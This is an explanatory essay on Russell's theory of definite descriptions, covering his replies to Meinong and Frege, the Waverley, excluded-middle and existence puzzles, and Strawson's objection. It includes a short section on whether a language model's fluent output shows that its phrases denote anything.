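# Russell's theory of definite descriptions and whether fluent language generation requires denotation

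## The question and the ideas it needs

The theory of definite descriptions is an account of how phrases such as "the King of England" work in sentences. In *On Denoting*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1905) compared "The King of England is bald" with "The King of France is bald". The two sentences have the same grammatical form. In 1905 England had a king, Edward VII, and the first sentence seems to be about him. France had been a republic since 1870 and had no king, so what is the second sentence about?

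Russell compared the sentences "The King of England is bald" and "The King of France is bald". The first is about a man, not an idea or a form of words. "By parity of form", the second ought to be about whoever "the King of France" picks out, but that phrase picks out nobody. One would therefore expect the second sentence to be nonsense, yet any reader of English understands it, and Russell thought it "plainly false", which nonsense cannot be. The comparison also supports the argument that a machine's grammatical and fluent output does not show that its words pick anything out.

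Russell classified a phrase as a *denoting phrase* purely by its grammatical form, so "a man", "every man" and "the present King of France" all qualify. A *definite description* is a denoting phrase of the form "the F", in the singular. Its *denotation* is the one object that fits it, if exactly one does. Since France has no king, "the present King of France" is a denoting phrase with no denotation. A description that nothing fits is an *empty* description.

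### Some logic

A *proposition* is what someone asserts with a sentence, and it is either true or false. An English speaker who asserts "Snow is white" and a German speaker who asserts "Schnee ist weiß" assert the same proposition. A *truth value* is truth or falsity. "Paris is in France" has the value true. A *predicate* is an expression that ascribes a feature to a thing, as "is bald" does in "Edward is bald". Replacing "Edward" with a gap, written "x", gives "x is bald", which is neither true nor false until something fills the gap.

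A *quantifier*, such as "everything", "something" or "nothing", indicates how many of the possible fillings make the frame true, whereas a name fills the gap itself. In Russell's version, "Everything is bald" means that "x is bald" is true for every x. "Nothing is bald" means that "x is bald" is false for every x, so "nothing" does not refer to an object.

This matters because a quantifier can occupy the same position in a sentence as a name. Russell's chapter *Descriptions* (1919) compares "I met Jones" with "I met a man". If the man was Jones, a speaker who says "I met a man, but it was not Jones" is lying but not contradicting himself, as he would be if "a man" stood for Jones. Such a phrase can also be meaningful when nothing fits it, since anyone who knows what a unicorn would be can understand "I met a unicorn". Logicians had treated pairs like "I met Jones" and "I met a man" as alike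 in form, and Russell said they had been "misled by grammar".

### Why an empty phrase looks like a problem

The problem comes from a natural view of meaning. On this view, a subject phrase has its meaning by standing for a thing, the predicate ascribes a feature to that thing, and the sentence is true if the thing has the feature. This seems right for "Edward is bald". But it implies that a subject phrase that stands for nothing has no meaning, so the whole sentence should be meaningless too.

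It would also make a sentence's meaningfulness depend on events. Russell borrowed a case from *The Tempest*, in which a king fears that his son has drowned. The king might say, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son." If Ferdinand had drowned, "my only son" would have had no denotation, but the remark would still have been true, and people could have understood it without knowing whether he had drowned.

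One way to keep the picture is to find a thing for every phrase. Russell had come close to this himself. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) he used "term" for anything that can be an object of thought, held that every term "has being", and included among his examples a chimaera, the fire-breathing monster of Greek myth. (His position was not quite that simple. The same book contained a theory of denoting that he later described as very nearly Frege's.) P. F. Strawson, a later critic of Russell, laid out the reasoning that leads to such a view. As NPTEL's *P.F. Strawson*, an online course module, reports it, the argument concerns the sentence "The King of France is wise" and has four steps:

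1. The phrase "the King of France" is the subject of the sentence.
2. If the sentence is significant, it is about the King of France.
3. If no King of France exists in any sense, the sentence is not about anything, and so not about the King of France.
4. The sentence is significant, so a King of France must exist in some sense or other.

Strawson and Russell both thought this argument was bad, but each premise looks harmless on its own, so they had to find the fault. Russell eventually denied that "the King of France" is the subject in more than a grammatical sense, because he came to treat "the" as a word like "every" and "nothing". The two best-developed answers he inherited avoided the conclusion in other ways.

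### Meinong: objects that do not exist

Alexius Meinong (1853–1920), an Austrian philosopher and psychologist at Graz, accepted that talk about the golden mountain is talk about something, but denied that this thing has to exist. His slogan was deliberately paradoxical: "There are objects of which it is true that there are no such objects." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong*, he resolved the paradox by giving "there are" two senses, one meaning only that the mind can direct itself at the object and the other attributing being to it.

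The slogan rests on the independence of "so-being" from being, a principle Meinong took over from his pupil Ernst Mally. It holds that what an object is like does not depend on whether the object has being. So the golden mountain is golden and a mountain although no such mountain exists, and the round square is round and square although none could exist.

Meinong's view is more plausible than its reputation suggests. "The golden mountain does not exist" is true, and it seems to be true *of* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* gives a related reason to doubt that the idea of a nonexistent object makes sense, which is that a speaker who truly denies that a thing exists seems to have to presuppose that it does. Meinong could take such denials at face value. Russell recalled in *My Philosophical Development* that he had found Meinong's argument convincing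 until he developed his own theory.

Russell's main objection in 1905 was that these objects break the law of contradiction. The round square would be round and, because it is square, also not round. The existent present King of France would exist, because the phrase describes him as existent, and would also not exist. Meinong had a reply, at least for the round square. He could distinguish ascribing the feature *non-round* to an object from denying that the object is round. The round square has the features *round* and *non-round*, but it does not follow that it is both true and false that the object is round, which would be a strict contradiction. Later philosophers built the denial into the description itself, as in "the square such that it is not the case that it is square", and Meinong's distinction does not help with such objects.

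By 1919 Russell had broadened his complaint. Logic, he wrote, "must no more admit a unicorn than zoology can". He also attributed to Meinong the view that the golden mountain must have "some kind of logical being". This is not quite fair, since Meinong classed it among the objects that lack being, though he wavered over whether mere availability to thought might be a borderline kind of being. Meinong's position survived Russell's attack. In *Meinongianism*, Reicher (2025) examines several modern reconstructions, all of which keep the central claim that some objects do not exist.

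### Frege: sense without reference

The German logician Gottlob Frege, whose work Russell knew well, began from a different puzzle. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to the planet Venus. If the planet were the whole meaning of each phrase, "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" would mean that Venus is Venus. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) points out, astronomers had to discover that the two were the same.

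In 1892 Frege concluded that meaning has two aspects. The *reference* of an expression is the thing it picks out. Its *sense* is the way it presents that thing, for instance as the star that appears in the morning. Two phrases can have the same reference but different senses, which is why an identity statement can be informative.

On Frege's account, an empty phrase has a sense but no reference. His example was a sentence about Odysseus coming ashore on Ithaca fast asleep. A reader grasps the same thought whether or not Odysseus existed. Since a sense is enough to make a sentence significant, Strawson's four-step argument fails at the step from "the sentence is significant" to "the sentence is about the King of France". But Frege also held that the truth value of a sentence depends on the references of its parts, so if a part has no reference, the sentence has no truth value. The drawback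 is that "The King of France is bald" comes out intelligible but neither true nor false, whereas Russell was sure it was false.

Sentences without a truth value cause trouble in logic, so Frege was willing to stipulate a reference for empty phrases when doing logic. Russell reported that under this procedure "the King of France" would denote the null-class, the class with no members. He conceded that this might cause no logical error but called it "plainly artificial". That seems right, at least about ordinary speech, because someone who wonders whether the King of France is bald is not wondering about a class.

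Russell also argued that the distinction between sense and reference cannot be stated coherently. Suppose a speaker wants to discuss the sense of the phrase "the first line of Gray's Elegy". If he talks about "the meaning of the first line of Gray's Elegy", he refers instead to the meaning of the line itself, "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day". He cannot start from the object either, because endlessly many phrases can denote the same object, so there is "no backward road" from it to one particular sense. The passage is notoriously hard to follow, and philosophers still use Frege's distinction despite it.

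(Anyone who turns to the 1905 paper should know that Russell there writes "meaning" for Frege's sense and "denotation" for Frege's reference.)

### How a language model produces a sentence

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, applies the ideas of Frege and Russell to large language models. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It is trained to predict the next token in existing text, such as "mat" after "the cat sat on the". To generate text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one in line with those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats on the longer text. The probability of a complete sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where the bar means "given". The model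 generates "the present King of France" by the same process as "the present King of Spain". No separate step compares the finished phrase with the world, though this leaves open what training may have built into the probabilities.

Besides continuing text, many current systems accept images, search the web, query databases and run code. The model uses the images and results, along with the text, to predict its next token. A system may therefore search for the French head of state before replying about the King of France.

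### Four questions

Suppose such a system prints "The present King of France is bald", and someone objects that it does not know what it is talking about. The objection could be about any of four things.

- Does the *sentence* have meaning?
- Does the *phrase* "the present King of France" denote?
- Does the *system* refer to anything when it produces the phrase?
- Can the system *tell* whether the phrase denotes?

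These questions are different even where no machine is involved, but people easily confuse them, partly because the answers tend to agree in ordinary conversation. A friend who mentions "the capital of France" has produced a meaningful phrase that denotes Paris, is referring to Paris, and knows that there is such a place. But "the King of France" is meaningful and denotes nothing. Now suppose a child who cannot yet read lays out word cards at random until they form "the capital of France". Exactly one city fits that description, but philosophers who agree about that may disagree about whether the child has referred to it.

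The question about telling needs the most care, because fluent, well-informed people can be wrong about whether a phrase denotes anything. Russell's examples of phrases that denote nothing include "the revolution of the sun round the earth". For centuries astronomers used that phrase or its equivalents fluently, calculated with it, and believed that it described something real. His paper also includes a description of the solar system's center of mass at the moment the twentieth century began. Nobody has ever perceived that center of mass, but anyone who knows a little mechanics can be certain that the description denotes exactly one point.

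## Russell's analysis of "the"

Russell classified a phrase as denoting by its form alone, regardless of how many things, if any, it fits. He distinguished three cases. A denoting phrase may denote nothing, as "the present King of France" does. It may denote one definite object, as "the present King of England" did in 1905. Or it may denote ambiguously, as in his example "a man", which "denotes not many men, but an ambiguous man".

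In his 1919 chapter *Descriptions*, Russell mocked the idea that "a man" stands for an indefinite man who is nobody in particular. If someone listed every man in the world, he wrote, nothing would be left over that could be "the 'a man'". His 1905 paper had already shown how to do without this indefinite man, and the same method removed the need for a King of France.

### Phrases without a meaning of their own

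Russell wrote C(x) for any sentence with a gap marked by x, such as "x is bald". He took as basic the notion that C(x) is "always true", meaning true for every x, and defined the others using it and negation. "Something is bald" means that it is false that "x is bald" is false for every x. He shortened this to "'x is bald' is not always false".

A phrase with a noun in it takes one more step, which is to move the noun into the frame.

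- "I met a man" becomes: "I met x, and x is human" is not always false.
- "All men are mortal" becomes: "if x is human, x is mortal" is always true.
- "No men are immortal" becomes: "if x is human, then 'x is immortal' is false" is always true.

The translations keep the ideas of being human and of meeting, but no part of them corresponds to "a man" or "all men". Russell's principle was that denoting phrases "never have any meaning in themselves", although every proposition expressed with them has a meaning.

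The phrase "a man" is still intelligible, just as "the average family" is in "The average family has 1.8 children". That sentence means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 1.8, and no part of this longer version stands for a family with 1.8 children. Russell thought that "a man", "every man" and "the King of France" all work this way. A theory that explains the whole sentences in which such a phrase occurs leaves nothing about the phrase unexplained.

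Salmon (2005), in *On Designating*, traces what each word contributes to a sentence on Russell's account. "Every author is a genius" means that everything, if it writes, is a genius. The sentence ascribes universality to a conditional feature, being a genius if one writes. "Every" contributes the universality and "author" contributes part of the feature, so the two words contribute to different parts of the analysis. The case of "a unicorn" is similar. In *Descriptions*, Russell held that the word "unicorn" is significant in just the same sense as the word "man", but that the phrase "a unicorn" has no meaning of its own. Someone who supposes that it does will look for the thing it means and end up positing an unreal animal.

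### From "the father of Charles II" to a formula

Russell considered phrases containing "the" to be "by far the most interesting and difficult of denoting phrases". His example was "The father of Charles II was executed", which is true because Charles II's father, Charles I, was executed in 1649.

Russell analyzed "the father of Charles II was executed" by first stating the relation between father and son without the word "the", as "x begat Charles II". He then added a uniqueness condition, because "the", strictly used, implies that there is only one. (He conceded that people talk about "the son of So-and-so" when So-and-so has several sons, but thought "a son" would be more correct.) The condition is that, whatever y may be, if y begat Charles II then y is identical with x. The predicate adds that x was executed. Russell then stated that the whole combination is not always false, which means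 that some x meets all of these conditions at once. In ordinary English, somebody begat Charles II, nobody else did, and that person was executed.

"This may seem a somewhat incredible interpretation", Russell remarked, and he asked the reader to wait for the reasons. The method is quite general. Let F stand for any description and G for any predicate. In modern notation, "The F is G" becomes

∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

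The sign ∃x means "there is at least one thing x such that", ∀y means "for every thing y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The formula has three clauses inside its outer brackets.

- Fx: x is F. Together with the opening ∃x, this is the existence condition, that at least one thing is F.
- ∀y(Fy → y = x): anything that is F is x. This is the uniqueness condition, that at most one thing is F. The letter y ranges over everything, including x itself, so the clause rules out a second F without ruling out the first.
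- Gx: x is G. Since the opening ∃x covers the whole formula, this is the same x that is F.

In logical notation, "Edward is bald" contains a letter that stands for Edward and fills the gap in "x is bald". The formula for "The F is G" contains F twice, G, two quantifiers and an identity sign, but nothing that stands for the F. Russell said the phrase "has been broken up". Strawson's four-step argument that the King of France somehow exists therefore goes wrong at its first step, because although "the King of France" is the grammatical subject of the sentence, the proposition has no such subject. Salmon points out that, on Russell's theory, replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "a unique author of *Waverley*" throughout would leave the proposition unchanged.

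In *Descriptions*, Russell said that "The author of *Waverley* was Scotch" implies three statements, namely that at least one person wrote *Waverley*, that at most one person did, and that whoever wrote it was Scotch. The three together imply the original, but no two of them do. The need for the first is the least obvious. If nobody had written *Waverley*, the second would still be true, and so would the third, in the logician's sense, because there would be no author to serve as a counterexample. If two Scots had written it together, only the second would be false, and if one English person had written it alone, only the third would be.

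Russell also had a more compact version, which a logician today would write as

∃x(∀y(Fy ↔ y = x) ∧ Gx)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Read from right to left, the first clause implies that x itself is F, since x is identical with x. Read from left to right, it implies that nothing else is.

(Russell's own shortest version of "Scott is the author of *Waverley*" began "Scott wrote *Waverley*". His fellow philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that these differ, because a blind author such as Milton may compose a work without writing it down. Russell accepted the correction "with equanimity".)

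Leaving out the predicate gives an analysis of existence. "The F exists" means that exactly one thing is F, or ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x)). If nothing is F, or if several things are, "The F is G" is false whatever G may be. Speaks (2007), in *Russell's 'On denoting'*, raises a difficulty by asking whether "The book is on the table" can be true if more than one book exists. Taken literally, the uniqueness condition implies that it cannot.

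Russell's analysis also makes "The present King of France is a king" false. "The present King of France is the present King of France" is false too, as Russell noted in 1919. "x is x" is true for every value of x, so that sentence would have to be true if "the present King of France" could replace x the way a name does. But it is a description, and a rule about all values of x does not apply to a description until someone has shown that exactly one thing fits it. Russell used this point against an old proof of the existence of God. The proof is that the most perfect Being has all perfections and existence is a perfection, so the most perfect Being exists. Written out in full, the first premise already includes the claim that there is exactly one most perfect thing, and the proof gives no reason to believe that.

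### George IV and the author of *Waverley*

Russell thought that puzzles serve roughly the same purpose in logic as experiments do in physics, and he tested his theory on three of them. One concerns the novel *Waverley*, which had appeared anonymously in 1814. George IV wished to know whether Walter Scott had written it. The puzzle arises from applying to the king's question a rule that seems indisputable: if a is identical with b, either may replace the other in any proposition without changing its truth value.

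1. George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*.
2. Scott was the author of *Waverley*.
3. So George IV wished to know whether Scott was Scott.

Russell doubted that "the first gentleman of Europe" took any such interest in the law of identity. His solution starts by writing statement 1 out in full. Let W mean "wrote *Waverley*" and let s stand for Scott. What George IV wished to know was whether

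∃x(Wx ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = x) ∧ x = s)

or in words, whether exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and that person was Scott. No part of this stands for the author of *Waverley*, so there is nothing for "Scott" to replace. Statement 2 has the same structure. It looks like "a is identical with b", but it is a claim that somebody uniquely fits a description and is Scott, and the rule about identical things does not apply to it as it stands.

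The sentence about George IV has another reading, which Russell illustrated with a story. A guest, on first seeing a yacht, said to its touchy owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is". The owner replied, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is". The guest meant that the size he had expected was greater than the yacht's actual size. The owner took him to mean he had thought the yacht was larger than itself. The two readings differ in whether the yacht's actual size belongs inside or outside the report of what the guest thought.

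"The author of *Waverley*" can likewise come outside what George IV wished to know:

∃x(Wx ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = x) ∧ George IV wished to know whether x = s)

Russell observed that the statement "Exactly one person wrote *Waverley*, and George IV wished to know whether that person was Scott" would be true if the king had seen Scott at a distance and asked "Is that Scott?" The king need never have heard of the novel, because the speaker supplies the description. On this reading, substituting "Scott" for the description keeps the statement true, since George IV did wonder, about the man who was in fact Scott, whether he was Scott.

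Russell called the description's occurrence here a *primary occurrence*, meaning that the analysis applies to the whole sentence and the description has wide scope. In a *secondary occurrence*, the analysis applies only within a subordinate part of the sentence, such as the part that says what the king wanted to know, and the description has narrow scope. English often uses the same words for both, but logical notation prevents the ambiguity because the quantifier's position fixes its scope.

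### The King of France and his wig

The *law of excluded middle* holds that either "A is B" or "A is not B" must be true. Russell pointed out that, by this law, either the present King of France is bald or he is not. But France has no king, so he would not appear on a list of everything that is bald or on a list of everything that is not.

Let K mean "is now King of France" and B mean "is bald", and let ¬ mean "it is not the case that". "The King of France is bald" translates as ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx), which is false because France now has no king. "The King of France is not bald" has two readings.

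- With the description in primary occurrence, it is ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ ¬Bx). Exactly one thing is now King of France, and it is not bald. This is **false**, again because nothing is K.
- With the description in secondary occurrence, it is ¬∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx). It is not the case that exactly one thing is now King of France and is bald. This is **true**.

Excluded middle requires only that a proposition or its denial be true. "The King of France is not bald" denies "The King of France is bald" only when "not" covers the whole sentence, and on that reading it is true, so the law holds. On the other reading it is not the denial, so both sentences can be false. Russell treats "the" as a quantifier like "every", and "Everyone in the room is bald" and "Everyone in the room is non-bald" can both be false in the same way.

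The ambiguity goes unnoticed in most conversation for a simple reason. If exactly one thing is F, then the two readings of "The F is not G" are either both true or both false. They come apart only when nothing is F or when several things are. (Strawson later rejected the first step, and denied that someone who now says the King of France is bald says anything false.)

The same device settles the remark that Russell imagined for the king in *The Tempest*, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son". Suppose Ferdinand has drowned and the king has no other son. If the description "my only son" belongs only to the second half of the sentence, the remark means that if Ferdinand is not drowned, then the king has exactly one son and Ferdinand is he. This is true, because the "if" part is false and logicians count any such conditional as true. If the description has wide scope, the remark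 means that the king has exactly one son, and that if Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is he. This is false because the king no longer has a son, but the king almost certainly did not mean this.

### Denying that something exists

Russell's remaining puzzle concerns the proposition "A differs from B". If it is true, there is a difference between A and B. If it is false, there is no such difference, which we can express by saying that the difference between A and B does not subsist. But how, Russell asked, can "a non-entity be the subject of a proposition"? If every subject must have some kind of being, it is always self-contradictory to deny that something has being.

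The puzzle depends on treating "the difference between A and B" as a subject. Let D mean "is a difference between A and B". Then the denial is

¬∃x(Dx ∧ ∀y(Dy → y = x))

which means that it is not the case that exactly one thing is a difference between A and B. The speaker has not first picked out a difference and then denied that it has being. "The present King of France does not exist" has the same form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Descriptions* describes what the speaker denies as a general claim about the world, that it contains exactly one present King of France. One could give the description wide scope here too. The sentence would then mean, of the one and only King of France, that he does not exist, and on Russell's theory that is false.

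LaCroix (2019) notes in *What Russell Can Denote* that a denial of existence can be true either because nothing fits the description or because more than one thing does. On Russell's analysis, "The senator from Ohio does not exist" is therefore true, since Ohio has two senators, though few English speakers would put it that way.

### Denotation as a by-product

Russell's analysis explains sentences containing "the author of *Waverley*" without mentioning any relation between the phrase and Scott. He still wanted to say that the phrase denotes Scott, so he defined denotation afterwards. For a denoting phrase "C", at most one entity x can make "x is identical with C" true. If there is such an entity, it is the denotation of "C".

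At first this looks circular, since "C" turns up inside the definition and "C" has no meaning by itself. But a sentence that contains "C" does have a meaning, and the analysis provides it. "x is identical with the author of *Waverley*" means

∃z(Wz ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = z) ∧ z = x)

which is true if x is Scott and false if x is anyone else, so Scott is the denotation of "the author of *Waverley*". Put K for W and it is false for every x, so "the present King of France" has no denotation. The uniqueness condition explains why there cannot be more than one.

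Frege had made the truth value of a sentence depend on what its parts refer to. Russell first explained what a whole sentence containing a description means and when it is true. He then used certain sentences of that kind to explain what it is for a description to denote. He noted the difference in a footnote, writing that on his own theory "there is no meaning, and only sometimes a denotation".

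So the meaning of "The King of England is bald" in 1905 did not depend on Edward VII. If the monarchy had fallen, the sentence would have kept its meaning, and only its truth could have changed. People can therefore understand a description, and learn a good deal from it, without knowing what it denotes. Russell noted in *Descriptions* that in a detective story, propositions about "the man who did the deed" accumulate until the reader can work out that it was A who did it. The same holds in mathematics, where Russell took "m − n" to abbreviate "the number which, added to n, gives m". If only the positive whole numbers are in question, "3 − 5" has no denotation, and any proposition in which it has a primary occurrence is false. The statement that 3 − 5 is even is thus intelligible but false.

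Salmon says that, on Russell's theory, a sentence about the author of *Waverley* is about Scott only in "an extremely attenuated sense". Strictly, it is about the property of having been the only one to write *Waverley*, and it concerns Scott only as whoever has that property. A description therefore only simulates the way a name denotes, and Salmon suggests that Russell should have called the simulated relation "pseudo-denoting". He thinks Russell regarded this relation as the chief virtue of the theory because it explains how people can think about things they have never encountered. Russell later held that people can think directly only of things they are acquainted with. Salmon himself is inclined to believe that descriptions in English really do designate things.

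### What the analysis replaced

Two years before *On Denoting*, Russell held a very different view. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, a proposition literally contains the things its words stand for, so the proposition that Edward is bald contains Edward himself. A description works indirectly, by standing for a *denoting concept*, an abstract item that occurs in the proposition and makes it about something else. The word "the" is valuable because it provides "unambiguous denoting of a single term". On the usual reading, the proposition that the author of *Waverley* was Scotch contains a denoting concept rather than Scott, and it is about Scott because that concept denotes him. The 1905 analysis eliminated the denoting concept and put no single item in its place.

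The Russell scholar Peter Hylton has argued that Russell's old theory could already deal with the King of France, because the 1903 book allowed for denoting concepts that denote nothing. LaCroix replies that Russell did have to abandon the old theory. He separates three questions: how a sentence with an empty description has meaning, whether anything corresponds to the King of France, and whether the sentence is true. He concedes that denoting concepts can answer the first two. But he argues that a theory must also make "The present King of France does not exist" true, and if a proposition is true because of the things it is about, an empty concept leaves that proposition with nothing to make it true.

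The 1903 text suggests that Russell ran into difficulties before anyone else raised them. Cohen (2022), in *Denoting Concepts and Ontology in Russell's Principles of Mathematics*, examines Russell's proposal that all propositions supposedly about what an empty concept denotes are false. Cohen observes that some of these propositions would then have negations that are also false, a problem that the distinction between primary and secondary occurrence later removed. Russell gave up the proposal for a different reason: "chimaeras are animals" appears to be true. In the end he rejected that proposition altogether, although elsewhere in the same book he listed chimaeras among the things that have being. Cohen also disputes the usual reading of the theory. He thinks that a proposition about the Cs had to contain both the concept and the Cs themselves, collected into a whole. If so, empty concepts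 could never have served Hylton's purpose, because there is no collection of chimaeras for a proposition to contain.

Cohen traces the change through the manuscripts that followed. Later in 1903 Russell began to worry about what people know. Anyone can grasp the proposition that Smith's wife has blue eyes without having met her, which makes it hard to see how she could be part of what they grasp. A hearer can also understand a remark about "the present Prime Minister of England" without having heard of Arthur Balfour, the Prime Minister at the time. Russell tried to separate what a proposition means from what it denotes, and assigned Smith's wife to the denotation. This made it increasingly hard to explain how anyone could talk about the meaning of a description rather than the thing it denotes. After several attempts to repair the old theory, the theory of *On Denoting* first appears in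 a 1905 manuscript, *On Fundamentals*.

By then Russell saw all his rivals as facing the same choice. They could find a denotation for phrases that seem to lack one, or they could give up the idea that a proposition containing a denoting phrase is about its denotation. Meinong had supplied nonexistent objects, and Frege the null-class. "The only son of Mr. So-and-so", where the gentleman "has a fine family of ten", would denote the class of his sons on Frege's plan. Russell rejected the assumption that made such measures seem necessary. On his analysis, "The round square is round" means that exactly one thing is both round and square, and that it is round. This is false, and it doesn't require any object to be both round and not round. Meinong counted the sentence as true, and many people will have some sympathy with him. Since he had a reply to the charge of contradiction, the better argument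 for Russell is that his analysis gives such sentences definite truth values without adding any objects.

Russell's remaining argument against his rivals concerns the first line of Gray's *Elegy*. Its interpretation is still disputed, but the three-clause analysis does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Salmon quotes the logician Alonzo Church, who thought that Russell had merely confused using an expression with mentioning it. Some commentators think the target is Frege and others think it is the theory of 1903, while Proops (2019), in *Two Theories of Meaning in Russell's 'Gray's Elegy' Discussion*, argues that Russell was attacking two of his own earlier theories. Rosenkrantz (2017), in *A Reconstruction of Russell's Gray's Elegy Argument*, defends the argument as a success against Frege, a thesis that many have disputed. Levine, in *On the "Gray's Elegy" Argument* (2004), finds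 it less forceful against Frege than against Russell's own earlier views, and Ito (2023) proposes another reading.

### Apollo, Homer and other disguised descriptions

Russell included "Apollo" and "Hamlet" among the denoting phrases that denote nothing, although neither looks like a denoting phrase, since neither contains "the", "a" or "every". He had to class them with descriptions because of his view of names. In *Descriptions* he defined a name as a simple symbol that directly designates an individual, which is its meaning. A name with no bearer would therefore have no meaning, and neither would any sentence containing it. But "Apollo drove a chariot" is intelligible, so "Apollo" is not a name in this sense. It abbreviates whatever the classical dictionary gives as its meaning, say "the sun-god", and the three-clause analysis applies as before. "Apollo drove a chariot" is false, and "Apollo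 does not exist" is true.

A similar argument applies to people who may well have been real. Scholars have asked whether Homer existed. If "Homer" were a name in Russell's strict sense, the question would make no sense, because a word is a name in that sense only if it names something, so Homer's existence would already be settled. Russell thought the scholars used "Homer" to mean something like "the author of the Iliad and the Odyssey" and were asking whether exactly one person wrote both.

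Speaks points out that names also raise the puzzle about George IV. Someone might wonder whether Scott was Sir Walter without wondering whether Scott was Scott. Russell's answer was that such a person is using the names as descriptions, "the person named 'Scott'" and "the person named 'Sir Walter'". If they are used purely as names, "Scott is Sir Walter" is as trivial as "Scott is Scott". He came to believe that all apparent names except "this", "that" and a few similar words are disguised descriptions. He wrote that even taking "Socrates" to be a name was "a very rash assumption".

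The claim that ordinary names abbreviate descriptions is the part of Russell's theory that has aged worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Descriptions* reports difficulties collected by the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, including the difficulty of saying which description "Aristotle" abbreviates. A historian may think of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander the Great, and a historian of the Church may think of him as the leading influence on Aquinas. If each has a different description in mind, the name seems to have a different meaning for each of them. If only one description is correct, a defender of the theory has to explain what makes it correct. John Searle proposed that a name goes with a bundle of descriptions and that its bearer must fit enough of them. This removes the need to choose one description, but someone still has to decide which descriptions belong in the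 bundle and how much each counts.

Saul Kripke raised a deeper problem with replacing names by descriptions. Aristotle might have been run over by a chariot and died at age two. If a description replaces his name, the supposition becomes that the philosopher who studied under Plato and taught Alexander was run over at age two, which could hardly have happened. A defender might give the description wide scope, so that it picks out the actual man and the supposition concerns him. Kripke replied that the difficulty does not depend on words like "might", because one can ask whether the plain sentence "Aristotle was run over by a chariot at age two" would have been true if things had gone differently.

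These difficulties also affect empty names, since people associate different descriptions with "Santa Claus". But Russell's analysis of "the F" does not require names like "Apollo" or "Aristotle" to be disguised descriptions, so someone can accept Kripke's point about names and still accept Russell's account of "the King of France".

### A denoting phrase from any proposition

The puzzle about the difference between A and B had led Russell to something more general. "Out of any proposition", he wrote, "we can make a denoting phrase". Take a proposition in which one thing, a, has a relation R to another, b. From it we can form the phrase "the relation R between a and b". If a does have that relation to b, the phrase denotes an entity. If a does not, it denotes nothing. (He added that this entity is not the proposition itself, which is there to be asserted or denied whether or not it is true.)

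Russell gave the example of "the revolution of the earth round the sun" and "the revolution of the sun round the earth." Both phrases are correct English and contain the same words, but only the first denotes something, because the earth goes round the sun. One can't tell which phrase denotes without knowing which body goes round the other.

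## What happens when nothing fits the description

On Russell's analysis, every simple sentence of the form "The F is G" is false when nothing is F. P. F. Strawson argued against this in *On Referring* (1950), and philosophers still disagree about it.

### Strawson on what people do with phrases

Strawson pointed out that people can use the same sentence to say different things. Someone who said "The King of France is wise" in the reign of Louis XIV was talking about Louis XIV, and someone who said it in the next reign was talking about Louis XV. One may have been right and the other wrong. Strawson concluded that truth and falsity belong to the statement somebody makes with the sentence on a particular occasion, not to the sentence itself.

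Strawson held that the phrase "the King of France" does not itself refer to Louis XIV or Louis XV, but a speaker can use it to refer to either. Referring, he wrote, is "something that someone can use an expression to do". The meaning of the phrase is a set of general rules for using it, and a person can know those rules without knowing who is king, or whether anyone is. Strawson remarked that he could take his handkerchief out of his pocket but not the meaning of "my handkerchief". If he was right, these rules explain how people understand a description that nothing fits, and Russell did not need to break the phrase up to account for this.

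*Strawson* (2008), a handout by the philosopher S. Marc Cohen, explains what goes wrong when someone says today that the King of France is bald. The speaker has to identify something and attribute a feature to it. If the identification fails, the speaker has not attributed baldness to anyone, so the question of truth does not arise.

Russell and Strawson agreed that the speaker implies that France has a king, but they disagreed about the kind of implication. On Russell's theory "The King of France is bald" *entails* that there is a king, so if there is none the sentence is false. On Strawson's view the speaker *presupposes* it, so if there is none the statement is neither true nor false. (In 1950 Strawson wrote only of "a very special and odd sense of 'imply'". He adopted the word "presuppose" two years later.)

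Strawson's best evidence was how people respond. He thought that if someone seriously told you that the King of France is wise, you would point out that France has no king rather than reply "That's untrue". The linguist Kai von Fintel gives further evidence in *Would You Believe It? The King of France Is Back!* (2004). His sentence "If the king of France is wise, James (the Francophobe) will be quite disappointed" still suggests that France has a king. Entailments do not usually survive after "if". "Edward is a bachelor" entails that Edward is unmarried, but "If Edward is a bachelor, his aunt will be disappointed" does not suggest that he is unmarried. A follower of Russell can give the description wide scope over the conditional, but then has to explain why hearers so readily choose that reading.

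According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson thought that no single account could cover every use of "the". He therefore did not mean to replace Russell's theory with an equally general one. In Cohen's pair of examples, "The whale struck the ship" is about one animal, while "The whale is a mammal" is about whales in general.

The drawback of Strawson's view is that some meaningful sentences are neither true nor false when people use them. Cohen thinks this is easiest to accept when the speaker breaks a rule for a word that depends on context. If someone points at an empty street and says "She is on fire", it is natural to say that he has stated nothing, because the rules for "she" require somebody to point at. But many descriptions contain no such word, and Cohen suspects that Strawson's case is persuasive largely because of examples that do.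 Russell had made the same complaint.

### Russell's reply

Russell answered in 1957, at 85, with *Mr Strawson on Referring*. He wrote that he was "totally unable to see any validity whatever" in Strawson's arguments, and he left readers to judge whether senility was the cause.

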